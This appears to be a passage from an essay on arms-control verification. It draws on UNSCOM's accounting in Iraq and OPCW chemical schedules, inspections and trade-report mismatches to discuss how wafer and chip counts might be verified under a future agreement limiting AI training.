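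Even a small shortfall can depend on an assumption about a much larger quantity. An appendix in the Parliament of Australia's *The Material Balance of Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* presents UNSCOM's chemical figures as a balance, with 412.5 tonnes of bulk agent left after the Gulf War, all destroyed except 1.5 tonnes of VX. But the table also relies on an assumption that Iraq fired 80% of its weaponised agent, or 2,652 tonnes, during its war with Iran. If Iraq fired only 79%, another 33 tonnes would need explaining.

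Missiles are easier to count than litres of agent, but gaps in the accounts raised suspicions about them too. The Arms Control Association notes that UNSCOM had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq imported. The CIA still inferred from the gaps that Iraq had kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles, presumably allowing for false destruction claims and missiles Iraq had built itself.

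Iraq had lied so often that suspicion was reasonable. In 1998, it demanded that UNSCOM either prove that banned items remained or declare that Iraq had complied. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information. Putting the burden of proof on Iraq was sensible, since otherwise a state could benefit from burning its records. But Iraq would have lacked complete records whether it had secretly destroyed all its weapons or kept some, so the missing records did little to show which it had done. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, warned the Security Council in February 2003 against concluding that items existed just because they were unaccounted for, though he didn't rule it out.

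After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles, only some old chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992, but could not document all of the destruction. Iraq had worked on making its own growth medium in the 1990s, but the group found no direct evidence that anyone had used it to grow anthrax after 1991. Iraqi scientists told interrogators that in 1991 they had poured anthrax onto the ground near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and had kept quiet because they feared his reaction. If so, part of the gap was anthrax that Iraq had made but no longer had.

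Syria shows that the opposite assumption is dangerous too. Its government declared a chemical arsenal in 2013, but inspectors found gaps in the declaration, which Syria later amended 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and work on six more chemical agents. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017, after the declared stockpile had been destroyed.

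### Chemicals judged by their purpose

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention in 193 countries, found those gaps. It also monitors an enormous civilian industry. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close relatives with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin.
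- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can also be made into mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas that is now an ingredient of plastics.

The ban itself covers any chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is in the schedules. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains this rule, called the general purpose criterion. Chlorine is not in any schedule because water companies everywhere need it, but filling a bomb with it breaks the treaty. The criterion also covers newly invented chemicals. The parties didn't add the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules until 2019, but using them as weapons was already illegal when assassins used one in Salisbury in 2018.

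Instruments can't measure intention, so the Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes only if their types and quantities fit those purposes. UNSCOM applied the same test in Iraq when it compared the drums of growth medium with what a hospital could use.

Companies report chemicals only above certain yearly amounts. The table lists the main thresholds, along with inspection figures from the OPCW (2025) report on its work in 2024.

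| Type of site | Declare above | Inspect above | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g for research laboratories | All declared sites | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

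Plants in the last row make unscheduled chemicals, such as ingredients for pesticides and medicines. Many can switch products by changing the ingredients and the reaction conditions, much as a fab switches by changing masks. Their declarations give total output only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and don't name every product. Such a total, like a wafer count, is weak evidence of what the plant makes. The OPCW uses the declarations mainly to choose which plants to visit. Inspectors there look for signs of scheduled chemicals, especially those in Schedule 1.

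At 137 visits a year, inspectors would need about 32 years to see each of the 4,441 plants once. Of the 200 industrial inspections of all types in 2024, only six involved taking and analysing samples. None of the 200 ended with a formal uncertainty about compliance, but 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 of them, inspectors asked for more information in the declarations. Three more visits were to plants that turned out not to be open to inspection, because of errors in their declarations.

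### When exporters and importers disagree

The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing countries report about the same trade, similar to the nuclear check on shippers and receivers. For 2023, countries reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, of which 807 were above the declaration threshold. The two countries' figures disagreed for 567 of those 807 transfers (70%). These disagreements involved 89 countries.

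The annual report doesn't break these discrepancies down by cause, but they can easily arise even when both countries report honestly. Countries add up their trade by calendar year. If 40 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical leave port on 28 December and arrive on 10 January, the exporter reports them in one year and the importer in the next. A shipment may pass through a third country, which one side records as the destination or origin and the other ignores. Countries can set different concentration thresholds for reporting mixtures, and a small importer may not know that a product contains a scheduled chemical. One customs code can cover several chemicals, so customs records don't always resolve discrepancies. The OPCW (2025) describes a workshop where 28 participants from 16 countries discussed how to find and resolve them.

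The records agree much better for Schedule 1 chemicals. Countries declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both the sending and receiving countries reported 28 of them. Schedule 1 shipments are few and small, and both governments have to notify the OPCW of each one in advance, so neither has to reconstruct a year's trade from customs data.

A mismatch is far more informative for Schedule 1 transfers than for Schedule 2 and 3 transfers, because honest Schedule 1 transfers rarely produce one. Suppose a diversion would produce a mismatch 95% of the time, and an inspector thinks there is a 1% chance that a given transfer involves diversion. If honest Schedule 2 and 3 transfers mismatch 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, and a mismatch raises the inspector's suspicion to only about 1.3%. At the Schedule 1 rate of one mismatch in 29 transfers, the ratio is about 28 and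 the suspicion rises to about 22%. A single year with 29 transfers is a small sample, but the difference between the two rates is too large to be chance.

### Which features carry over to wafers

Advanced wafers could be handled like Schedule 1 shipments. They are separate objects, fewer than two dozen sites make them, and every pod that leaves a fab has a known destination. The fab and the packaging plant could each report every transfer, and a mismatch of even one pod would justify an inquiry. Growth medium and industrial chemicals lack these advantages. UNSCOM had to monitor 79 biological sites in Iraq alone, 13 of them breweries, distilleries and dairies. The UK government contacts about 350 organisations a year for its declarations, according to its *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*.

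Separate objects can still be miscounted. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies published an UNSCOM account of Iraqi munitions in which the overall total was off by several hundred. UNSCOM attributed the discrepancy to small errors in counting large piles. A fab avoids most such errors by keeping its wafers in pods with numbered slots.

The import figure for growth medium was hard to dispute because foreign companies had sold the medium to Iraq. Suppliers of blank wafers could provide a similar check on the number of wafer starts, but it would be less reliable if they were in the same country as the fab, because a government that wanted a false account could ask both companies to agree on one. Iraq's work on making its own growth medium would have weakened the check on imports in the same way.

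Comparing supply with ordinary demand works much less well for wafers. In a year, Iraqi hospitals needed only about 0.5% of the amount of medium the agency had bought, so almost the whole purchase was suspicious. By contrast, the 2,600 wafers needed for 100,000 accelerators are about 0.6% of the N3 wafers SemiAnalysis forecasts for phones in 2026, too small a share to show up in phone sales.

UNSCOM also faced the wafer inspector's main difficulty when it tried to account for Iraq's R-400 bombs. Iraq had made 1,550 of them and said it had destroyed more than 1,000 itself, including 157 filled with biological agents. Inspectors couldn't confirm from the wreckage that about 500 of these had been destroyed. They asked for records of the parachute tail sections, because the number of tails would give the maximum number of bombs. UNSCOM acknowledged that the number of tails wouldn't show how many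 bombs had held biological agents, or which agents. A wafer count likewise gives the maximum number of chips but doesn't show what the fab printed on the wafers.

A chip agreement could borrow the general purpose criterion and ban any chip made for forbidden AI training, whatever its design. A state could not escape the ban by splitting its accelerators into smaller dies or giving them slower memory. But a fab often doesn't know how its customers' buyers will use a chip, and the same accelerator can run a permitted service one week and a forbidden training run the next. Inspectors would have to check how chips are used where they are running. At the fab, they would need a list of suspect features, and designers would try to make chips that fall just outside it.

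The history of "unaccounted for" in Iraq applies almost unchanged to wafers. If a pod of 25 accelerator wafers is missing from a fab's records, its dies could have become at most about 950 working accelerators at a yield of 60%. They could also be in a scrap bin because a technician dropped the pod and didn't report it. An inspector's report would need to state separately how many wafers are missing, the maximum number of chips they could have produced, and any evidence that those chips exist. Otherwise, a minister reading it years later could mistake the maximum for a stockpile.
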